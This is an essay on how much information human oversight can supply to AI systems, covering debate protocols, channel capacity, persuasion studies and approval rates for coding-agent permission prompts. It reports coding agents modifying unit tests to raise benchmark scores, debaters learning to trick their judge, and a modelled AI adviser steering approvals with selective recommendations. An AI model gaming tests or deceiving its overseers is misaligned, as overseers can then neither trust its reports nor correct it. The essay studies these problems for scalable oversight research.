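Systems already exploit flawed objectives under far less optimisation pressure than the theorems assume. Marklund and colleagues compare their electricity-grid story to recent reports by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2026) of coding agents that modify unit tests to raise their benchmark scores. This satisfies the objective as written, because the score is based on passing tests and no rule prohibits changing them.

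In the GG24 contest, held the same year, repeated submissions had weakened the link between an entry's score and its quality even before the organisers published the answers. People did much of the optimising, so a search does not have to be superhuman to separate a score from what it was meant to measure.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell regard content recommendation as perhaps the clearest case of real harm. They write that ranking posts by engagement contributes to clickbait, misinformation, addiction and polarisation. Each of these has other causes, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm comes from the objective. Unlike a cheating coding agent, a recommendation system affects very many people before anyone can measure the effects.

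These cases support the general pattern in the theorems better than they support the predicted scale of the harm. The grid agent in Marklund and colleagues' story knows its surroundings thoroughly and has the power to change them, whereas a contest entry can at worst misdirect some grant money. Designers can usually patch a failure once they have identified it, but Marklund and colleagues warn that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. In the loophole example, removing one bad plan would leave every other rare loophole in place, and a test of 100 plans would miss each of them 99 times out of 100.

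## Checking AI work with a few bits of judgement

People could stop an AI system from exploiting a loophole if they could recognise a bad plan. Buterin's case for distilled human judgement depends on checking work being easier than doing it, and he uses sudoku as an example. To check a completed grid, a person confirms that each of its 27 rows, columns and boxes contains the digits 1 to 9. This takes a few minutes and gives a yes or no answer. There are 9^50 (about 5 × 10^47) ways to fill a puzzle with 50 empty cells, and normally only one is right.

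A Sudoku solution is unusually easy to check because the list of rules is short and complete. A legal contract has no such list, so its reader may have to think about every clause, and a misplaced comma can cost one of the parties millions of dollars.

### Finding a good plan by saying yes or no

Even when checking is easy, the AI system has to produce something worth approving. Suppose it proposes plans at random and one in 2^33, or about 8.6 billion, is good. Picking that plan out takes 33 bits of selection. A person who can only approve or reject will have to look at about 8.6 billion plans, which takes 16,000 years at one a minute. Each verdict provides only about four billionths of a bit because the answer is almost always no. If the person could instead answer yes-or-no questions that each split the remaining plans in half, 33 answers would be enough.

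Two commenters on LessWrong disagreed about which of these cases is more realistic. The sceptic supposed that one plan in 100 million is good and that a person needs ten hours to evaluate each, so finding one to approve would take about 100,000 years of work. The optimist replied that people can compare two bad plans and move toward the better one, much as the person teaching the simulated robot to backflip chose the better of two clips before it could flip. People can also point out which part of a plan is bad. A very capable AI system might predict which plans people would approve without having seen an approved one.

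The optimist thought many more than 33 bits would be necessary, with a 50% range of 1,000 to 100,000. No one could supply that many by approving or rejecting random plans, since 1,000 bits would require looking at 2^1000 of them. If each comparison supplies one bit and takes ten hours, 1,000 bits take about five years of one person's working time and 100,000 bits take about 500, an amount of labor a large company could afford. The optimist thought it unlikely that a method would supply 100 bits and then be limited by a fundamental obstacle rather than by expense.

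The sceptic agreed that comparisons help but doubted that they would yield even 33 bits in a reasonable time if each took ten hours. The sceptic pointed out that it is easy to tell whether a self-driving car has crashed but much harder to build one that never does. Another example was reversing a hash function, which scrambles data so thoroughly that an almost correct guess looks no better than a random one. The optimist had claimed only that the method works for most problems that machine learning usually deals with.

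I think the disagreement is mostly about whether a slightly better plan looks slightly better. With a combination lock it doesn't, so a person learns nothing by comparing two wrong codes. Improvements are easier to see in most written work, and today's models start much closer to a good answer than a random search does. A model that solves one problem in ten is only 3.3 bits short of a correct answer. But comparisons move the system toward whatever looks better to the person, which may not be what is better when the work is difficult.

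### A one-bit verdict on a long argument

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge to check work whose flaws a person would miss. Both systems see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements. The judge gives a one-bit verdict on which system said the most true and useful things, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser.

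"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a person asking two AI debaters where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters don't have to list every fact about beaches and temperatures. Each chooses the line of argument most likely to win, so one path through the possible arguments can stand in for all of them.

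Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, to show how far this could go. They replace the person with a computer program that has limited time. Alone, the program can solve problems in a class called P. If it is given proposed solutions to check, it can settle the larger class NP, which includes sudoku. If it judges a debate between perfect players, it can settle anything in PSPACE, which includes every problem a computer with a moderate amount of memory could solve, however long it took.

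For example, suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below 2^100 (about 10^30) and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one of the halves must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and so on. After 100 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime.

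The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly. In practice the method relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say only experiments can settle. In a first test, two programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit and argued about which digit it was by revealing six pixels to a judge, a small neural network. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% of the time with pixels the debaters chose. When the liar didn't have to commit to one false digit at the start, the second figure fell to 74.4%. The debaters also couldn't fake pixels, whereas an AI system arguing in words can invent facts.

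### How much the judge has to read

In the original theory of debate, the honest debater might need an infeasible amount of computation to win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates in which the honest debater needs only slightly more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. One debater writes out every step of the solution, the other points to one step that it says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. For an AI-written contract, people would read a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract was.

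The number of human judgements is a small constant if people always answer the same question the same way. They often don't, so a second version has the first debater state the probability that a person would say yes. In one example, the first debater is an AI system reviewing the research on caffeine and learning. It leaves out a study because it estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in the study's methods. If the other debater objects, a group of people read the study. The first debater wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

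That version needs a number of human judgements proportional to K², where K measures how much the final answer can change when people's answers shift slightly. The number does not grow with the length of the work. But with the constants in the published protocol, a single disputed step takes roughly 20 million judgements even when K is 1, because the judge has to measure the probability to within a fraction of a percentage point. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, and a practical system would presumably accept less certainty.

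*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits that the judge has to read. The first debater writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and the second gives the address of one that is wrong. The judge reads the address and then three bits, which are the operation's two inputs and its claimed result. That takes log₂ s + 3 bits for a computation of s operations, or 23 bits for a million operations and 43 for a trillion. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge has to read at least about 20 bits in any debate.

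These numbers measure something different from Buterin's few hundred bits. The 23 bits go from the AI systems to the judge, and only the verdict comes back. The problem is also a fixed mathematical function that everyone already knows, so the verdict contains no information about what people want. The 2026 paper leaves for later work how many bits a debate would need if it also had to consult people about their values.

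All of these proofs assume that the judge is right about the one step they are asked to check. The 2023 protocols allow people's answers to vary at random, but they treat the typical answer as the truth and leave open what happens if people are wrong about some kinds of question. They also assume that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, and that there is a complete argument that people could check by reading all of it.

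### Flaws that neither side can find

A dishonest debater can also break an easy question into parts that are too hard for anyone to answer. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that none contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly test that the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. Bob knows that one of Alice's claims is false but cannot say which, so he loses. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has come up in experiments as well as in theory.

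In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) change Bob's job to deal with arguments that contain a false claim nobody can locate. Alice still breaks the problem into claims, but Bob only estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that claim. A human judgement settles the last round. If one of 100 claims is false and nobody can tell which, Bob gives each a 99% chance of being true. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point and she earns very little.

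This protection has a drawback for honest debaters, because Bob can also cast doubt on good arguments by giving slightly low estimates. The guarantee for an honest Alice therefore depends on ρ, which limits how much the conclusion can change when the claims become slightly less certain. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, ρ is 4 for the claim that most of the studies find this. For an argument with 100 steps that must all hold, ρ is 100.

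After d rounds, the reward guaranteed to an honest Alice is 1/ρ^(d+1). For ten rounds that is about one four-millionth when ρ is 4, and 10⁻²² when ρ is 100. Bob has to be accurate enough to detect a reward that small, and the computation he needs grows with the square of the accuracy. So the method seems best suited to shallow arguments that rest on many independent pieces of evidence. The proof has also been hard to check. Chen, Li and Xun, who co-wrote the paper, found and fixed an error in the first version's main theorem, and the corrected version is from July 2026.

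### Experiments with fallible judges

Real judges are much less accurate than the ones in the theorems. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about a little-known subject, such as mirror life. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The share who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, accuracy showed no real change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

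This is good evidence that hearing both sides helps, but the verdicts are still weak. If each statement is equally likely to be the true one, a verdict that is right 57.6% of the time contains about 0.017 bits of information about which is true, and 300 such verdicts contain about five bits in total. If judges' errors were independent, a majority vote of about 70 judges would be right 90% of the time. Their errors are probably correlated, though, because people share many misconceptions. The best result for groups of people was 65.3%, from a weighted vote.

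Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. The accuracy of AI judges matters because developers need far more verdicts than people can give, and would have AI models supply most of them.

Debaters can also be trained on the verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses an AI judge to train a model on maths problems, and Carro and colleagues describe it as the first evidence that debate training makes a model exploit its judge less than ordinary training with AI feedback does. The judge must mark an answer wrong if it relies on an advanced theorem without proving it, because the model might have made the theorem up. In another experiment that Carro and colleagues cite, debaters trained with a weaker AI judge got better at maths but also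 learned to trick the judge.

The gap in ability between the judge and the debaters is likely to grow. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games, including debate, in which the overseer succeeded less often as the overseen system got stronger. Debate did best of the four at a given gap. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that adversarial debate is too demanding for weak judges, and has AI systems work together to reduce a disagreement to a few simple points that the judge can check.

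### When people are wrong in the same direction

More verdicts don't help if people keep making the same mistake. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, models a share α of cases in which human feedback is systematically biased. He compares two possible sets of preferences that differ only in those cases. In his calculation, each answer there leans slightly toward one set or the other, by an amount ε, and answers to all other cases are uninformative. After n questions, a system must still expect to lose, under at least one of the two sets, at least

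(γ/4) × e^(−nακ), where κ = 4ε × atanh(2ε)

Here γ is the loss from acting on the wrong set. Suppose 1% of cases are of this kind and answers to them split 60 to 40, so ε is 0.1. The system then needs at least 4,000 answers to bring the expected loss down to 1% of γ. If something could flag the biased cases, about 230 answers would be enough, though the system would have to look through about 23,000 cases to find that many biased ones.

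Both calculations fail for a harsher kind of error. Suppose that 60% of people choose a confident diagnosis over a hesitant one. The confident diagnosis may usually be better, and people can often tell, or it may usually be worse, and people trust confidence too much. The recorded answers are the same in both cases, so neither a million more answers nor a flag that only marked the case as difficult would help. Gaikwad describes one of his two possibilities as a world in which people tend to favour the worse option. That description seems to fit this harsher case better than his formula does. As with inferring preferences from behaviour, the missing information has to come from other evidence, such as what later happened to the patients.

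### When the AI chooses the evidence

A person with perfect judgement can still learn nothing useful if a misaligned AI system decides what they see. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) models a person trying to guess a string of bits. An AI system sees the bits and sends messages to get the person to guess 1 as often as possible. The person knows in advance how the system chooses its messages and draws the right conclusions from them.

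Suppose a person approves or rejects drafts, 30% of which are good, and the quality of each draft is independent of the others. An AI system advises the person and wants as many approvals as possible. Without advice, the person rejects everything and is right 70% of the time. The system's best strategy is to recommend every good draft and three sevenths of the bad ones. It then recommends 60% of all drafts, and exactly half of those are good, so the person has no reason to refuse and approves them. The person correctly approves 30% of all drafts and correctly rejects 40%, so they are still right 70% of the time. The person now seems to be telling good drafts from bad, and the system's advice carries about 0.28 bits of information per draft about quality, but the person's decisions are no better than before.

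Yachbes and Tardos prove that the person gains nothing from the advice when the bits are independent. When the bits are related, the AI system can't always mislead the person about one without revealing something about another, so the person may gain. The advice can close at most half the gap between the person's accuracy without it and perfect accuracy, so accuracy never rises by more than half. In the best example they found, with six bits, accuracy rose by about a quarter. The model includes only one AI system, and a second with different goals might reveal what the first left out.

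People also respond to how an argument is presented. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people chatted by text about British policy questions and rated their agreement before and after. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and prepared for about eight hours on average. Compared with a neutral chat, the debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI systems shifted them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. In another test, AI systems raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers did.

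The AI systems seem to have won mainly by saying more. They averaged 294 words a reply, sent almost at once, while the human debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited an AI system to replies of about human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Limiting how much an AI system can write to a judge may be an easy safeguard. Carro and colleagues capped each turn of their debates at 100 words to keep readers' attention, which may also have made the debaters less persuasive.

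These conversations were about policies, where there are no agreed correct answers. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far people's opinions moved, which can't show whether people had learned something or had been talked into a view they would later regret. But the results do show that an AI system can substantially change the opinions that people would be asked to supply as its objective.

### Separating the preference from the pitch

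The more a reviewer's verdict depends on how the AI presents its work, the less the verdict can reveal about the reviewer's preferences. Suppose a reviewer follows their own preference one time in five and the AI's pitch the rest of the time, and the pitch is equally likely to favour approval or rejection. The verdict then matches the preference 60% of the time and the pitch 90% of the time, so it carries about 0.03 bits about the preference and 0.53 bits about the pitch. The record would still show an ordinary mix of approvals and rejections.

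Researchers can test whether verdicts reflect reviewers' preferences or the pitch by showing the same work to similar groups with opposite pitches. If most verdicts change with the pitch, they are weak evidence of preferences. Researchers can also ask for reviewers' own views before showing them the pitch, as Carro and colleagues did. Either test could have shown how much the AI recommendations in Deep Funding's voting tool influenced its jurors.

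A verdict can also be reliable without revealing anything about preferences. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a debate over a large change to a program that narrows to whether the version of a library in use matches the documentation. A person can look that up, and no argument will change the answer. People's preferences for the program entered much earlier, when somebody decided what would count as a flaw. A verdict reveals the most about preferences when the reviewer can check the facts independently and only has to weigh priorities, such as whether a faster program is worth an occasional crash.

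## Oversight as a channel with limited capacity

A verdict settles one question about one piece of work, but new questions keep coming up when an AI agent runs for days. People then have to steer the agent as it works, so we need to compare the bits per hour they supply with the bits per hour it needs. Channel capacity is the greatest rate at which information can pass reliably through a link, in this case the link from people to the AI system.

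### Requisite variety

The best-known limit on control is the law of requisite variety, which the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby stated in his 1956 textbook on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. The Cybernetics Society reproduces his short version, "only variety can destroy variety", where variety means the number of distinct states something can be in. According to Psych Safety's summary of the book, *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a controller needs at least as many distinct responses as the situation has possible states.

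For example, suppose a random shock turns a 16-position dial by anything from 0 to 15 places, and the controller can turn it back by 0, 4, 8 or 12. Even with perfect information about the shock, the controller can only guarantee that the dial lands in one of four positions. The shock has four bits of variety and the controller's responses have two, so two bits remain in the outcome. Ashby later connected the law to a theorem of Shannon's, under which a correction channel can remove no more noise than its capacity.

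A small regulator can't counter more variety than it has, but it can select a larger regulator that can. Ashby made this point in the book's last chapter, which is about amplifying regulation. For example, a homeowner who picks one of 1,024 heating controllers uses ten bits, once, and the controller then corrects the temperature many thousands of times. The law therefore doesn't necessarily rule out human control of a fast AI system, even though a person who answers one yes-or-no question a minute has only 60 bits an hour with which to counter everything that might go wrong in thousands of actions.

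Buterin's jury does something similar when it picks the list that will answer a million questions. Selection doesn't break the law of requisite variety, because the variety comes from whoever built the controller or wrote the list. Whoever selects a controller also has to be able to tell a good one from a bad one, perhaps before seeing it deal with the worst disturbances.

### How fast mistakes grow

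The data-rate theorem from control engineering gives a more precise result for systems that change over time. If a system's uncorrected error grows by a factor of *a* at every step, the controller has to receive at least log₂ *a* bits per step on average to keep the error within bounds. If the error doubles at every step, the minimum is one bit per step.

Suppose a delivery robot is somewhere within a strip of pavement one metre wide, and its error doubles at each step. After one step the strip is two metres wide. A one-bit message, "left half" or "right half", narrows it to one metre again, and the controller can steer accordingly. If the message comes only every second step, the strip doubles in width every two steps and is about a kilometre wide after 20 steps.

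Controlling an error that grows by 10% per step takes only 0.14 bits per step, or about one bit every seven steps, and an error that dies away by itself takes none. The number of bits needed per step depends on how quickly mistakes compound. A system that sorts a million unrelated photographs may need less steering than one that makes 50 decisions that each build on the last.

In 2000 the physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd showed that a controller that observes a system can remove more uncertainty about its final state than the best blind action can, but by at most one bit for each bit observed. Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and its only button reverses it. Pressing the button blindly leaves one bit of uncertainty, but a person who looks first gains one bit and can make sure the lamp is off. If the lamp also has an "off" button, looking is unnecessary.

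### Disturbances and goals

None of these results requires the bits to come from people. A thermostat corrects for cold weather and open doors with its own thermometer, and its owner only chooses the temperature. Choosing among 20 settings twice a day takes at most 8.6 bits a day, and far fewer if the choices follow a routine the thermostat can learn. People need to send new goals only as fast as their aims change in ways the system can't predict. Even a group that rewrites a 300-bit objective from scratch every month sends about ten bits a day.

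This division of labour is the best reason to think that a slow human channel can direct a fast system, but it stops working when the system can't measure what people care about. A coding agent can test whether a program runs, but often not whether it is the program the user wanted. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use such agents why they step in. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% cited a risky or destructive command. These developers were mostly correcting the agent's understanding of the goal, which a compiler can't check.

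Such misunderstandings can also compound. If an agent misreads the task at the start and builds everything else on that reading, its error grows like the robot's, and the user has to send corrections as fast as the agent works.

Disturbances can also raise new questions about goals even when nobody's aims have changed. If the heating oil runs low in January, a household has to decide whose room stays warm, which it never had to consider before. An AI system that changes the world quickly will raise such questions quickly, so how fast people need to supply goals depends partly on the system's speed.

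A system may also influence people's aims, as the AI systems that out-argued champion debaters did. The messages people send back then partly reflect what the system told them. This problem does not arise in Marklund and colleagues' theorems on fixed objectives, because the designer's preferences do not change while the agent works.

### When more feedback does not help

In the preprint *The Alignment Bottleneck*, Cao (2025), an independent researcher, places the limit inside the person. Cao models feedback in two stages. A person has a target U, which is what they want from a piece of work. They form a judgement H about the work, then express it as feedback Y, such as a rating. Each stage can pass on only so many bits, so the feedback can't carry more information about U than the narrower stage allows. Cao expects the narrower stage to be forming the judgement, in which case a faster way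 of expressing judgements would make little difference.

In the simplest case, the target is equally likely to be any of M possibilities, each of which calls for a different response. If the feedback carries at most C bits about the target, any system must choose the wrong response in at least this share of cases (or zero, if the formula gives a negative number):

1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M

For about a million possible targets, log₂ M is about 20. With five bits of feedback, the system is wrong at least 70% of the time, and with ten bits, at least 45%. The number of training examples does not appear in the formula, so Cao concludes that extra labels alone cannot overcome the limit and that more complex values need a channel with more capacity.

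The conclusion holds when the target keeps changing but is misleading when the target is fixed. In the model, each case has its own target, and the system receives one piece of feedback about it. The system can learn from a million earlier cases how to interpret feedback well, but not what the next person wants. When many answers concern a single fixed target, their information accumulates, so C has to include all of it.

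Deep Funding's first jury had a fixed target of this kind. Specifying a ranking of 45 projects takes 186 bits, and the jurors' choices of which project mattered more carried perhaps 100 to 130. If all rankings were equally likely beforehand, any method using only those choices would get the exact ranking wrong at least 46% of the time if they carried 100 bits, and at least 30% of the time if they carried 130. With twice as many equally informative answers, this lower limit would fall to zero.

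Cao also argues that if training continues after a model has extracted the useful signal from its feedback, the model can still improve its score by learning patterns in how people give feedback. For example, if reviewers tend to rate confident answers highly, it can learn to sound confident. Cao considers this consistent with reports of sycophancy, in which models flatter users or agree with them too readily. Cao recommends treating this as an interface design problem, in which designers measure how much information people can supply, simplify the tasks, and decide which questions deserve human attention.

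### Ten bits a second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, by the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, estimates human capacity at about 10 bits a second. A typist working at 120 words a minute produces ten characters a second, each worth about one bit, and the paper finds rates of the same order in video games and memory contests. The senses take in something like a billion bits a second, so the brain discards nearly everything before a person acts on it.

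At 10 bits a second, sending 300 bits takes half a minute. A person who kept up that rate for a 2,000-hour working year would send 72 million bits, enough to type out the 20 books in the zookeeper's estimate of what it takes to keep people alive. Typing out the 10,000-book library would take about 400 working years.

People making a decision rarely spend their time entering information as fast as they can. The organisers of Deep Funding's second round expected a juror to need between 2 and 20 minutes for each comparison. In that time a person could type 1,200 to 12,000 bits, but the answer carries only about three. The scarce resource is the thinking needed for a useful answer, and a faster keyboard would not provide more of it.

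### Arguments for a wider channel

Elon Musk, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, has long argued that the link between people and computers is dangerously slow. People take in information quickly through their eyes but send it back slowly with their thumbs, and he fears that fast AI systems will leave them behind. He hopes that implants will let people keep up. Zheng and Meister doubt this. They suggest that Musk could use a telephone instead, because if the limit lies in how fast people think, an implant will also carry about 10 bits a second.

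MyToken's *Vitalik Buterin Criticizes Agentic AI, Calls for Editable Models and Neurotech Integration* covers a post of his from August 2025. Buterin was frustrated that developers try to make AI as "agentic" (able to act without supervision) as possible. He thought that giving people more ways to provide input while a system works would produce better results and be "better for safety". He was more excited about openly available models that are good at editing than about ones that only create things from scratch. He also imagined a brain interface that would show him a work as the AI produced it, detect how he felt about each part, and adjust the work.

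People can send an AI system more information without working faster if they have more chances to make a choice. Someone who reads a 1,000-word draft and approves or rejects it sends at most one bit. If the draft has 50 sentences and the reader marks each one "keep" or "change", the marks can carry up to 50 bits. Reading the draft takes about four minutes, and a person could send 2,400 bits in that time, far more than the marks require.

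Buterin's brain interface is harder to reconcile with his own steering-wheel proposal, which relies on a few carefully considered judgements. A moment of pleasure at a sentence involves no such consideration, and a system that learned to produce that reaction would learn to please. Editing has less of this problem, because a person who rewrites a sentence has to decide what it should say.

There is some evidence that closer involvement helps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites work on three systems in which people and agents together did better than agents alone. For *SWE-chat* (2026), Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues collected almost 18,000 sessions of open-source developers working with coding agents. They compared sessions in which the agent wrote over 99% of the code the developer kept, which they call vibe coding, with sessions in which both contributed.

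| Measure | Vibe coding | Both wrote code |
|---|---|---|
| Median cost per 100 lines kept | $2.71 | $0.92 |
| Median session time per 100 lines kept | 10.7 minutes | 5.5 minutes |
| Security flaws introduced per 1,000 lines | 0.47 | 0.15 |

However, the developers chose how to work and may have left the agent alone on different kinds of projects. The session times also leave out any coding the developer did before or after the session, which makes joint work look faster than it was.

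### What an approval carries

Agents often ask for input through a permission prompt, which a person answers with yes or no. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of these prompts. At that rate, each decision carries at most 0.37 bits. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the share is 97%, which lowers the maximum to 0.19 bits. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so a verdict on a plan can carry 0.96 bits, about five times as much as a verdict on a single command, though both take one click.

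These are upper limits, and the true figure is close to zero if the person doesn't look. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

As a rough calculation, suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and that people reject 13.6% of the dangerous commands and 3% of the others. Each decision then carries about 0.00015 bits about whether the command is dangerous, so a thousand decisions carry about 0.15 bits. Some rejections of harmless commands must reflect what users want, such as not wasting time, so the decisions carry more information about preferences than about danger.

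The testers were not working on their own projects, so they risked little by clicking yes, and Anthropic published the figures to justify a change to its product. But many users were already skipping some or all of the prompts. About half of command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

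In August 2026 Anthropic replaced most of these prompts on its individual and team plans with auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews each action and blocks those it classes as risky. This is an example of Ashby's amplification, because the user's one choice selects a regulator that makes hundreds. The classifier blocked 89% of the commands that the testers had seen. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that it allowed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user, who then has more reason to look at the request.

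Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety checks had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the sessions.

The user's one choice conveys almost nothing about what should count as dangerous. Anthropic defines most of that, though users can add their own rules. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

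### How often people step in

Written corrections carry much more information than approvals. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7%. Whether a user objects can therefore carry almost a full bit, and the text of the objection adds more. A 20-word correction is about 110 bits of text, which is more than 500 approvals could carry at the 97% rate, though some of those bits only reflect the choice of words.

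The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes a study Anthropic made of its users earlier in 2026. The study found that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that people grant more freedom as they gain experience. Even experienced users leave more than 90% of the agent's steps alone. Among customers who build directly on Anthropic's models, some form of human oversight covers 87% of actions on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

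The two studies differ on how often the agent asks for help. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code stops to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupt it. Baumann and colleagues found that it asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it and far below Anthropic's figure. Their sample includes simple tasks and covers only developers who agreed to publish their logs, which may explain part of the gap.

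How closely people oversee agents depends on the person. Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much independence they gave their agents, while the type of work explained 2.1%. Of all the developers, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review, and the share was only slightly lower, at 61%, among those who reviewed code carefully. It was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, compared with 43% among those who didn't. A similar gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The answers are self-reported and the sample is not representative, but the results offer little support for the idea that a warning will make people more attentive.

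Checking more often may not be the best remedy. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 71 cases in which a participant's agent produced work with a hidden defect. People caught more of these defects in the second round, apparently because they aimed their checks and understood the results better, not because they checked more often. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that developers also exercise much of their control before any prompt appears, during configuration and planning, which fits the high rejection rate for plans.

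### When an AI system should ask

A question is worth asking when the expected harm from a wrong guess outweighs the interruption. If a question takes two minutes of someone's time and a wrong guess takes an hour to fix, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above one in 30. If the mistake would take 1,000 hours to fix, the threshold is one in 30,000. Developers' preferences roughly follow this pattern. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted an agent to check in before it changes critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions are ambiguous.

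The rule assumes that the person's answer prevents the mistake. If people catch only 13.6% of errors, as the testers did, the two-minute prompt saves time on average only when the chance of an hour-long mistake is above about one in four. The agent also has to estimate its own chance of being wrong, and an overconfident agent will ask too rarely.

*Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) studies a toy version of the problem in which an agent must learn about the world and a person's preferences at the same time. At each step, the agent either tries one of several options or loses one point to ask the person about an option. Each option produces one of two outcomes, with unknown probabilities, and the reward depends on which outcome the person prefers and how strongly. The agent sees the outcomes but never the reward, so it can learn the person's preferences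 only by asking.

Several natural strategies do badly over a long run:

- An agent can ask all its questions at the start and then act on the answers. Jeon and Van Roy compare this to the current practice of collecting human feedback before releasing a model. However long the first phase lasts, there is some chance that the agent settles on the wrong option, and it then loses a little at every step forever.
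- An agent can ask at fixed intervals. If it asks every 100 steps, it pays at least 10,000 points over a million steps, most of them after it has learned nearly everything the answers could tell it.
- An agent can use Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks each action with the probability that it is the best one. Asking costs a point and is never the best action in itself, so this agent never asks.

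A method called information-directed sampling does better because it weighs each action's expected loss against the information the action would provide. It requests an answer when the answer is likely to change what it does, and its average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

Regular questions eventually stop being useful in this problem because the person's preferences never change. If preferences do change, the agent has to keep asking. Suppose a user has 100 yes-or-no preferences, and each has a 1% chance of reversing each day. Together they produce about eight bits of new information a day. An agent that asks about all of them daily gets only 0.08 bits from each answer. If it asks once a month, it gets 0.77 bits from each answer, but by the end of the month it is acting on out-of-date answers for about 23 of the 100 preferences.
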